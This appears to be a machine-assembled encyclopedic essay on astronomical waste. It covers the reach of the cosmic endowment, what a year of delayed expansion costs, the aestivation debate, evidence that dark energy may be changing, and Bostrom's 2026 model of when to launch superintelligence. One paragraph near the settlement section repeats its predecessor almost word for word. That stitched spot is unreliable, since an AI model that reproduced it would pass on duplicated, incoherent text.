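# Misusing cosmic resources compared with delaying expansion or going extinct

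## What are cosmic resources, and how can a civilization waste them?

Cosmic resources, sometimes called the cosmic endowment, are the matter, energy and usable time that a civilization starting from Earth could reach and control. Almost all of them lie far outside the solar system and, as far as anyone knows, are unused. Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to Nick Bostrom's short paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Since then, a fairly small group of philosophers has asked how much a civilization would lose by reaching these resources late, by going extinct first, or by surviving and using them badly.

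Most of this writing belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral tasks today. Much of it starts from total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, no matter who has it or when they live. Because nobody knows how the future will go, the writers compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

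### How much could a civilization reach?

The expansion of the universe limits how far a civilization can travel. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together in the Local Group, but the distance to everything outside the group is growing. This growth is accelerating, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space. A spacecraft heading for a galaxy beyond a certain distance would therefore never arrive, even at the speed of light and with unlimited time.

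The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, named the region inside that distance the affectable universe: everything that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. Its radius comes from a short calculation. Let a(t) stand for the scale of space at time t compared with today, so that a is 1 now and 2 once the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Light always crosses one light year per year. On a map of the galaxies as they stand today, though, a year of travel at time t only moves the light forward by 1/a(t) light years. Adding up all the years from now on gives the radius:

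$$r = \int_{\text{now}}^{\infty} \frac{c \, dt}{a(t)}$$

In the standard cosmological model, the scale of the universe, a(t), eventually doubles about every 12 billion years. If it did so from today onward, light would cover about 8.7 billion light years, measured in today's distances, in the first 12 billion years and half as much in each 12 billion years after that. The total would approach 17.3 billion light years but never exceed it. Space is currently expanding somewhat faster than this assumes, and with the measured values Ord gets 16.5 billion light years. The figures in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) nearly agree. Light can cover 62.90 billion light years over the whole history of the universe, past and future, and has covered 46.20 billion so far, which leaves 16.7 billion. Astronomers can see much further than that, so fewer than 5% of the galaxies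 in the observable universe are still within reach.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that 20 billion galaxies are still reachable, which matches Ord's figure. Ord multiplies the volume by an estimated 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light years on a side, which gives about 17.5 billion, and rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. The number of stars is less certain. He puts it between 10²¹ and 10²³, so the round figure of 10²² could be ten times too high or too low. Bostrom's estimate is much lower, at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, according to a page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

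Speed probably accounts for much of that gap. Ships that hold a steady fraction of light speed can reach the same fraction of the maximum distance. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships traveling at a tenth of light speed can reach a thousandth of the matter they could reach at light speed. Ships that coast do worse, because the expansion of space slows them down.

A civilization may also be unable to use much of the matter it reaches. Ord points out that dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, and the thin plasma between galaxies together make up 98% of all matter. But stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as energy, so a civilization that learned to exploit black holes might get far more energy than one that only collected starlight. Time looks less scarce, since travellers at light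 speed would reach half of the available galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, and the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

All of this assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density. Cosmologists describe its behaviour with a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and constant density corresponds to w = −1. When Ord wrote in 2021, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. A civilization could still reach only finitely many galaxies for any w between −1 and −1/3, but that limit disappears if w is above −1/3. If w is below −1, the expansion of the universe would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilization might have much less time than the standard picture allows.

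Bostrom chose to consider only the Virgo Supercluster, a small part of the reachable universe, and noted that the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilization will have settled parts of it first.

### Could anyone actually settle it?

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) makes the most detailed case that a civilization could spread to other galaxies. It uses only techniques compatible with known physics, and it assumes that people will eventually learn to copy whatever nature already does and to automate any task. Since a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree, the paper supposes that a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid and copy itself using sunlight and rock. Automated mines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Each batch of collectors powers more mining, so the work speeds up and finishes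 in about 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, then fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy, and the probes carry rockets only for braking. In the most energy-intensive version, the launches use about six hours of the swarm's output. If the self-copying machine has to weigh 500 tonnes, they use 11,400 years of output, which is still very little time on a cosmic scale.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest points of their intergalactic probe design. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so they send 40 probes to each galaxy. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, getting beyond the Local Group would become problematic. Their design also assumes a fission rocket that runs at 90% of its theoretical efficiency, while they estimate that current reactor designs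 could reach a little over 50%. Ord adds that a craft has to survive millions of years between galaxies and still be able to brake and build on arrival, which would be especially hard with living humans on board.

Technology may also never advance far enough to make all this possible. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that such a limit would have to hold for every technological species, which they see as a lot to assume. I don't find that reply very convincing if the limit comes from physics, since physics is the same everywhere.

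That reply loses force if the ceiling comes from physics, which is the same for everyone.

The number of galaxies a civilization can reach depends on how fast its probes travel. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, and probes launched at 99% could reach 4.1 billion. Both numbers are well below 20 billion, partly because the probes coast and partly because the count includes only bright galaxies.

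### Three ways to lose it

A civilization can waste cosmic resources by starting its expansion late. If its first launches leave a thousand years later than they could have, and everything else stays the same, then at Ord's rate of about three galaxies a year, about 3,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies move out of reach during the delay. A thousand years of starlight also goes unused. The delay cost is the share of achievable value lost this way.

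A civilization can waste cosmic resources by dying out. If an asteroid killed everyone next century and no other intelligent species took over, the stars would burn down with nobody there to use their energy. Extinction is the clearest kind of existential catastrophe, which is any event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

A civilization can also survive and settle the galaxies on schedule, but misuse their resources. Misuse means controlling resources but putting them to uses far less valuable than the best feasible ones. For example, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society that divides the resources of space equally among everyone alive, with little room for trade. Many of the owners have no use for their share and squander it.

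The border between misuse and existential catastrophe is blurry. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, so irreversible misuse might well qualify. The distinction is still useful because people living through an asteroid strike know that something has gone wrong, while people in a badly used universe may be content.

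What counts as waste also depends on one's values. On some environmentalist views, and on some views that give overriding weight to preventing suffering, settling other star systems would itself be a catastrophe, and it would be best to leave most of the cosmos alone.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the worthwhile lives that never happen because settlement is delayed, and he argued that this loss matters far less than the risk of never settling at all. Later writers often mean something else by it. The EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* collects examples, including Carl Shulman writing in 2012 of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity. According to the entry, the phrase typically refers to failed or flawed expansion in discussions of longtermism, so it can cover both extinction and misuse. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for that broader idea.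 Readers have to check which loss a writer means, since the sizes may differ enormously.

### A scale for comparing the losses

Moorhouse and MacAskill provide a common scale for comparing a late start with extinction or misuse. Extinction has a value of 0, and a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. Because a value of 1 is set at the top ten-thousandth of possibilities, even a modest chance that intergalactic settlement works is enough to put a widely settled universe at or near 1, at least for someone who thinks more flourishing is better.

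On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, a future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Other values between 0 and 1 are set the same way. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A mostly-great future is one worth more than 0.5.

If a civilization has a 70% chance of a future worth 0.3, and otherwise goes extinct, the expected value of its future is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

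The definition works for any moral view that ranks all gambles consistently (one that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory). It doesn't require anyone to count units of happiness, and it covers views on which people are sometimes wrong to bring about the best outcome. It leaves out views on which some outcomes can't be compared.

It also makes the numbers stronger claims than they look. If a peaceful, rich future is worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than having the peaceful one for sure. Many people would recoil from the coin toss, and anyone who still thinks it worse on reflection must value the peaceful future at more than 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own view, that most futures fall far short of the best, is not intuitively obvious when put this way.

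Different moral views can give the same future very different scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives without spreading beyond the solar system. An illustrative table in their essay scores it 0.0001 on a view where value keeps growing with scale, and 0.8 on two views where value levels off. Someone who finds the three views equally likely could average the scores and get about 0.53 (the essay prints 54%). But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this average assumes the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. They call that assumption arbitrary, and other ways of comparing the views can change which option comes out best.

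## How much is lost by expanding later?

Bostrom opened *Astronomical Waste* by describing suns that heat empty rooms and unused energy that disappears into black holes. He then asked how many people that energy could support. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already used the rate at which entropy rises to estimate that each century of delay in settling our galactic supercluster loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives. (Entropy is roughly a measure of how much of a system's energy can no longer do work.) Bostrom set that figure aside because it assumes a civilization could capture all of the usable energy being lost, and no known technology comes close.

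### Counting the lives

Bostrom's own estimate needs only three round numbers. The Virgo Supercluster holds about 10¹³ stars. A civilization with advanced nanotechnology could build a computer around each star that performs 10⁴² operations per second, a figure he took from an unpublished manuscript by R. J. Bradbury. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating a person's surroundings would add little. So the number of minds that the supercluster could run at once is:

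$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If each of these minds lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

His second version assumes that each star supports 10¹⁰ biological humans, so someone who doubts that a simulated mind has a life worth counting can still use it. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives, about a thousand times the number of people alive today.

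He thinks this is a huge loss on many moral views besides utilitarianism. These include any view that doesn't discount a person's welfare because many other people are also happy or because that person lives later. The main exceptions are person-affecting views, on which creating extra happy people is no gain.

### The same loss as a share

By this count, settling the supercluster one second earlier would add 10²⁹ lives. Bostrom argues that a utilitarian still shouldn't put everything into faster technology, because the lives lost to delay are a tiny share of the lives at stake.

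If the stars stay useful for a billion years, or ten million centuries, the supercluster could support 10⁴⁵ lives in total, at 10³⁸ per century. Extinction would lose all of them, and a year of delay would lose 10³⁶, or one in a billion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save 1% of them in expectation, or 10⁴³ lives, which is as many as a delay of ten million years would lose.

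This matches Bostrom's published estimate that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He doesn't show the calculation, but he explains that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically affect lasts years or decades. One billion years is the shortest lifespan that fits his description, and a longer one would lengthen the acceptable delay proportionally.

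The most doubtful inputs cancel out. If Bradbury's computers were a million times slower, the loss per century and the total would both shrink by a factor of a million, and the share would stay the same. What matters is how long the resources last and how likely the civilization is to survive. Let T be the number of years for which the resources are useful and p the chance of survival before anyone reduces the risk. Raising that chance by one percentage point breaks even with a delay of d years when (p + 0.01)(1 − d/T) = p, which gives:

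$$d = \frac{0.01\,T}{p + 0.01}$$

If T is a billion years, d is 10 million years when p is 99% and nearly 20 million when p is 50%. A lower chance of survival reduces the expected loss from delay, because starting late only loses resources if the civilization survives to expand.

On the billion-year assumption, a year of delay is worth accepting if it cuts the risk that settlement never happens by more than one in a billion. Bostrom's claim that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing is therefore somewhat stronger than his own arithmetic supports. A policy that cut the risk by one in a billion but delayed settlement by ten years would do more harm than good, since the delay would lose one part in a hundred million of the value. One person's effects on the risk and on the timing are both usually minute, so the comparison depends on the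 ratio between them.

### Galaxies that move out of reach

The Virgo Supercluster was a deliberately small example. With the 10²² stars that may be reachable at light speed, the same method gives 10⁴⁷ lives lost per century of delay, a billion times more. The share lost barely changes, but it has to be derived differently, because the universe's expansion moves some stars out of reach during the delay, in addition to the time lost.

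The reachable radius of 16.5 billion light years shrinks by one light year per year. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, a small fractional change in the radius produces a change three times as large in the volume:

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx 3\,\frac{\Delta r}{r} = \frac{3}{16.5\ \text{billion}} = \frac{1}{5.5\ \text{billion}}$$

Ord rounds the annual loss to one part in 5 billion. At one part in 5.5 billion, between three and four of 20 billion galaxies are lost each year, or just over three using his unrounded count of 17.5 billion. That is about 58,000 stars per second if the region holds 10²² stars, or about 5,800 if it holds only 10²¹.

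Reducing risk by one percentage point would then make up for a delay of about 55 million years if survival is otherwise nearly certain, and about 108 million years if the chance of survival is 50%. Bostrom's figure of over 10 million years therefore still holds under this method, by a wide margin.

Ord (2020) argued in *The precipice* that only the relative loss matters, though he granted that losing whole galaxies every year might seem to call for a desperate rush. In his later paper on the edges of the universe, Ord writes that a year's wait would be justified by an improvement of one part in 5 billion in the chance of success, in the quality of what the civilization achieves, or in the speed of its spacecraft. For speed, a gain of one part in 16.5 billion would be enough, because faster ships reach proportionally further and a gain of that size restores the lost radius and therefore the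 lost volume.

The percentage lost also hardly depends on the ships' speed, because the maximum reach of a slower ship shrinks by the same proportion each year as that of light. Ord finds nearly the same losses for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Below about 2%, the result depends on which galaxies are nearby.

The yearly rate can't be extended forever. The table gives Ord's estimates for longer delays, along with the rise in the chance of survival that would make up for each delay if the chance started at 50%.

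| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Rise in survival chance that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 100 million years | about 2% | 1 percentage point |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | 12.5 percentage points |
| 10 billion years | about 80% | no rise is enough |

After a delay of ten billion years, a civilization that was certain to survive would get only 20% of the galaxies, which is worse than a 50% chance of getting all of them. This assumes that nobody else takes the galaxies in the meantime and that their value is proportional to their number.

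### Stars burning unused

While a civilization waits, the stars that stay within reach also burn up their fuel. Bostrom begins by describing this loss. Its size depends on whether the civilization can get energy from matter without stars.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, approximate a star's lifetime output as ten billion years of sunlight, scaled to the star's mass. This equals 0.068% of the star's mass-energy. The rest remains in the matter left after the star burns out.

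For a civilization that can only collect starlight, a year's delay wastes roughly one ten-billionth of all the light the stars will ever emit. Together with the loss of galaxies, this makes the total loss about one part in 3.5 billion a year, so one percentage point of risk is equivalent to about 35 million years of delay instead of 55 million. The estimate is rough because large stars burn out much sooner than average and small ones last far longer.

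Matter falling into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as energy, about 84 times the share that a star radiates in its whole life. If a civilization could collect that energy, it would lose only about 1.2% of the total by letting every star burn out unused. A single year of unused starlight would be a loss of about one part in 840 billion, around 150 times smaller than the loss from galaxies that move out of reach in the same year. Ord doesn't calculate the loss of starlight, but he too calls it insignificant if a civilization can use any reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter. He also warns that using black holes has its own engineering problems.

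Burning stars use up building material, but not much. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars currently ends up in black holes, where nobody can build with it, even if they can still extract energy. Large galaxies also blow some gas into the space between galaxies, but probably less than 4% of it escapes for good. Fusion also has a benefit, since it turns hydrogen into heavier elements that might make better computers. Over a trillion years, elements heavier than helium could grow to about 20% of ordinary matter.

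Each year of delay loses between one part in 5.5 billion and one part in 3.5 billion of the available resources, mostly because galaxies move out of reach rather than because starlight goes unused.

### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Sandberg and colleagues were mainly interested in a different puzzle, the Fermi paradox. The universe is old and large enough for other civilizations to have spread through it, but astronomers see no sign of them. Sandberg and colleagues proposed the aestivation hypothesis, named after the dormancy that gets some animals through a hot summer. Under this hypothesis, civilizations stay dormant through the hot early universe because they can compute far more once space has cooled.

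The argument starts from Landauer's principle, a physical limit on erasing information. To erase one bit at temperature T, a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At half the temperature, the same energy erases twice as many bits. A computer can in principle avoid most erasure by running its steps backwards to return to a clean state. But it still has to erase bits to correct errors and set up new memory, so a civilization with a fixed supply of energy can do only a limited amount of computation.

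Faint radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, this temperature halves each time distances double. It stops falling after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, because the accelerating expansion produces a tiny amount of radiation of its own. At that temperature, about 10³⁰ times lower than today's, each unit of energy could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. The mass-energy of the Earth alone could then power more computation than converting the entire observable universe into energy would today.

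Sandberg and colleagues don't think a civilization could get the full multiplier, because its computers would heat up unless they ran very slowly. At the lowest temperatures, they would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after erasing each bit to let the heat radiate away. The researchers consider a working temperature of 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic. Space will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years, and further cooling wouldn't make errors any rarer. Waiting until then would still allow about 300 million times as much computation per unit of energy as starting today.

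If they are right, a civilization that survives the wait gains enormously by using its resources late. But it still has to take control of them early, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. After roughly 100 to 150 billion years, nobody can leave their own group of galaxies. The aliens of the hypothesis therefore expand first and sleep afterwards. Waiting for the cold multiplies the value of every galaxy by the same factor, so each year of delay in setting out still loses one part in 5.5 billion of the total value.

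But a civilization that needs all its parts to stay in contact, for instance to run one enormous computation, could put off intergalactic travel for billions of years and lose almost nothing. Galaxies outside its home cluster would have to send back their results before they became isolated, while the universe was still fairly warm. Ord estimates that a billion galaxies helping in this way might achieve no more than a single galaxy working alone in 500 billion years' time.

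Sandberg and colleagues also argue that a more valuable far future strengthens Bostrom's case for reducing risk first, because it makes early extinction an even greater loss. Strictly, this raises the absolute stakes but doesn't change how many lost galaxies a given reduction in risk is worth.

In an online discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, one reader pointed out that current losses are astronomical even if tiny next to a 10³⁰ multiplier. Another asked why collecting starlight today should reduce the computation available later. These are good objections to the hypothesis as an explanation for the empty sky, because a sleeping civilization would have reason to build starlight collectors that astronomers could see. They have little effect on how much is lost by delaying, since a negligible share can still be a huge number of stars.

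### The reply from thermodynamics

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the multiplier rests on a mistake. They say that erasure uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's current entropy and its maximum possible entropy, rather than energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

Suppose a civilization has a hot tank and a cold tank. It can run an engine on the heat that flows between them and use the engine to erase bits, moving their entropy into the cold tank. This works until the tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the tanks were from equilibrium at the start. No heat goes out into space, so the temperature of space doesn't matter, and the civilization can erase the same number of bits now or in a trillion years.

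Sandberg and colleagues assumed that waste heat must go into the background radiation. They mentioned that other ordered systems could also be used to erase information, but presumed that somebody would first have to make such systems unless they occurred naturally. Bennett and colleagues reply that such systems occur naturally everywhere, because today's universe is full of hot and cold things that haven't reached the same temperature.

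The original argument does hold in a remote era, after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. The only difference left is the temperature difference between its matter and the cooling sky. The yield from using a drop in temperature grows with the square of the drop, so using many small drops one at a time yields almost nothing in total. If the civilization instead waits for the coldest sky, its yield is inversely proportional to the final temperature. Even then, it can put off the wait by trapping some of the background radiation in insulated containers and using them as extra tanks, for as long as it can find more matter to build with.

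Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of space gives a civilization an additional reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that is otherwise useless. They don't calculate how much a civilization loses by delaying a year. On their account, a civilization gains nothing by sleeping now, but it also loses nothing if its resources don't degrade in the meantime. Stars do degrade, because they radiate heat into open space, where nobody can recover the order that it carried away. Measured in energy, that loss is the small one calculated above.

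The reply seems to have the stronger argument on the physics, at least for a universe as far from equilibrium as ours. Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised his argument fairly, but they had to build the formal model themselves. Their model is simple and ignores how background radiation thins out as space expands, which they warn might undermine both sides. The dispute matters less than it seems to for deciding when to set out, because both papers give a civilization reason to claim its resources early.

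### If dark energy is changing

The figure of one part in 5.5 billion assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density, which is less certain now than when Ord wrote. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) measures how fast the universe has expanded by mapping millions of galaxies. *$\Lambda$CDM* (2025) reports that DESI's distances, combined with other data, give three to four sigma evidence that dark energy is changing. Chance alone would produce a three-sigma result about once in 370 tries. *Beyond $j=1$* (2026) reports the same range after DESI's second data release. This is suggestive, but physicists have seen results of that strength fade before, and the standard cosmological model still predicts exponential expansion (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025).

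*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible futures. In one, dark energy fades to almost nothing but never turns negative. Matter would then control the expansion again, and the scale of space would grow as time to the power of two thirds. The reachable radius is calculated by adding up light's progress year by year, and in this future that total would grow without limit. No galaxy would ever move out of reach, so a civilization that delayed would lose only the starlight emitted in the meantime and any galaxies that rivals took first. If it could also use black holes, a delay of billions of years might be worthwhile to reduce risk by one percentage point.

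This future has some support in the data, since the formula that best fits DESI has dark energy fading away. But that formula puts us at a very special time, shortly after dark energy appeared and just as it fades, and *$\Lambda$CDM* lists shortcomings in the formula.

The data also hint that dark energy once grew denser as space expanded. If that growth continued forever, it would tear the universe apart in a "Big Rip". *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) shows that a limited period of such growth, which is all DESI's results suggest, isn't enough to predict a Big Rip.

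Dark energy could also turn negative and pull the universe back together. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, tested a model in which a slowly changing field drives the expansion. They found a 93.8% preference for a future in which dark energy turns negative, which may end in collapse. In the best-fitting model of Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, space grows to 1.69 times its present scale over about 11 billion years, then shrinks and ends in a "Big Crunch" about 20 billion years from now.

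A crunch changes the calculation because a galaxy reached late would have little time left to be useful. A rough estimate can ignore changes in the scale of space and assume that ships travel near light speed. The number of galaxies reached then grows with the cube of the time since departure, and each is useful until the crunch, so the total, in galaxies multiplied by years of use, grows with the fourth power of the time available. With 20 billion years left, a year's delay loses four parts in 20 billion, or one in 5 billion. That is almost the same as in the standard model, so avoiding one percentage point of risk still justifies a delay of about 50 million years.

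However, there would be little reason to sleep through the warm era. The background radiation would never get colder than about 1.6 degrees above absolute zero, so waiting for the coldest moment could multiply the number of bits a unit of energy can erase by at most 1.69.

The date is uncertain. Luu and colleagues found that the data only loosely constrain the negative component of dark energy in their model, and that a version with ordinary, constant dark energy also fits acceptably. They used distances from the Dark Energy Survey rather than DESI, and acknowledge that in other studies using DESI's data, a similar model fits less well than the standard formula for changing dark energy.

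## When does delay matter more than this arithmetic says?

The case for putting safety ahead of speed assumes that a life a billion years from now matters as much as a life today, that nobody else is competing for the galaxies, and that twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much. Someone who rejects one of these assumptions may think that a year's delay loses far more than one part in 5.5 billion of the future's value.

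### If only existing people count

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers a simple person-affecting view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist. Almost anything we do changes who will be conceived later, so our choices mostly affect which people there will be and rarely make a particular future person better or worse off. In practice, the people who matter on this view are roughly those already alive.

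Suppose only people who already exist count morally, and none of them will live to use resources from other stars. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years in total. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one very important cause among several. A delay in settling space would not matter, because nobody who counts would live to benefit from settlement.

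Delay matters more if some people now alive could live long enough to benefit from expansion. Bostrom thinks medicine might learn to halt ageing within their lifetimes. Technological forecasts have a poor record, so he considers it unwise to put the chance below about 1%. He is less sure how much these people would gain. Extra money does little for someone who already has plenty, and Bill Gates doesn't seem much better off than many people with far less. But an advanced civilization might be able to turn resources into greater mental powers and much longer lives, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why those gains would taper off. A 1% chance of living a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years a person would otherwise lose to extinction.

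On these assumptions, humanity has to survive, and the people alive today also have to live long enough to benefit from expansion. Faster technological progress helps them do that even when it makes extinction more likely. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh death from old age against death in a global catastrophe, but he didn't say which should weigh more.

### Bostrom's 2026 model

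A closely related question is when launching AI systems far more capable than humans would be best for people now alive. Bostrom (2026) calculates this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting longer and better lives on Earth as the benefit and leaving out cosmic resources.

He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

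$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

People can also wait and make the launch safer. In the next version of the model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting pays as long as the fall in risk saves more life than ageing and disease take in the meantime. The best launch time is:

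$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the formula gives zero or less, the best time to launch is now. When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and under the formula it is best to launch once the risk is down to 18.6%. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

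| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 6.8 months | wait 8.2 months |
| 20% | launch now | wait 8.1 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 1.7 years |
| 80% | wait 14.3 years | wait 13.8 years | wait 4.6 years | wait 1.9 years |

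The waits are mostly short. If safety work is fast, most of it is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting helps little.

The 97% figure depends heavily on valuing the thousandth extra year as much as the first, which most people probably don't. If they care 3% less about each successive year, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, and the cutoff drops to roughly 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cutoff rises back to about 72%. Bostrom also considers people who are averse to gambling with their lives, which makes the waits somewhat longer.

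His practical suggestion comes from a version with two stages. Safety researchers will probably learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so waiting then improves safety more than waiting earlier. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Better medicine would justify a longer wait. If a treatment cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years, about as many people would die of ageing during a 50-year wait as during a ten-year wait today.

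The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less time or less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch, and a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would bring it forward. However, if life beyond about seventy adds little, young people have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people hold it mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with old age.

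A total utilitarian would launch much later from the same starting point. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of a launch against the other extinction risks that build up while humanity waits. On that approach, the best time to launch is when another year's delay would reduce the launch risk by no more than it adds in other extinction risk. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Existing people in Bostrom's model would launch after eight months, while the total utilitarian would wait about 29 years, until the risk had dropped below 1%. With no other extinction risks, only the loss of galaxies would limit the wait, and the best date would be about 176 years away.

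How long a total utilitarian would wait depends on how long waiting keeps reducing the risk, so they wouldn't necessarily wait millions of years even though delay loses little value. Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole to take, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept a higher risk.

### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI but is dismayed by Bostrom's paper. He objects that it ignores future generations and, even for existing people, measures wellbeing instead of what they want. He expects most people would not accept even a 1% risk of a global catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built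 superintelligence.

Responding to similar complaints in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out. The paper warns that its results don't support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or become a permanent ban.

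Jan Kulveit raised what seems to be the most damaging objection in that discussion, which is that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a count of healthy years misses both. Bostrom answered that concern for grandchildren favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He left the wish for the world not to end to later work. But people now alive have that wish, so a person-affecting view that respects what they want has to count it. It is unclear how strong the wish is. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose respondents didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

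The model also produces strange results in extreme cases. Bostrom notes that its risk figure can stand for the expected fraction of people killed. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would then count as a slight improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Someone can care only about existing people and still find that monstrous, because the model adds up life-years without regard to who gets them. One critic observed that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on a faint hope of immortality; by the model's arithmetic, a 3% chance of success would have been enough.

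The model also treats no outcome as worse than death. In another thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter argued that a near miss could leave many people in inescapable servitude to whoever controlled the AI, and that this would be worse than dying.

These objections weaken the case for accepting enormous risks, but they don't make delay harmless. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Someone who counts only existing people has to weigh those deaths against any gain in safety.

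### If later lives count for less

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. One reason to discount is that the benefit may never arrive, but the probability of survival already accounts for that. The more controversial reason is pure time preference, which is caring less about something just because it happens later.

If a person's concern drops by 1% for each year into the future, a life a century from now counts for 37% of a life today, a life in a thousand years for 0.004%, and a life in ten thousand years for about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even the 10³⁸ minds that Bostrom thinks the Virgo Supercluster could support would count for about two millionths of one present person if they lived ten thousand years from now. They couldn't live there anywhere near that soon, because the cluster at the supercluster's centre is more than 50 million light years away.

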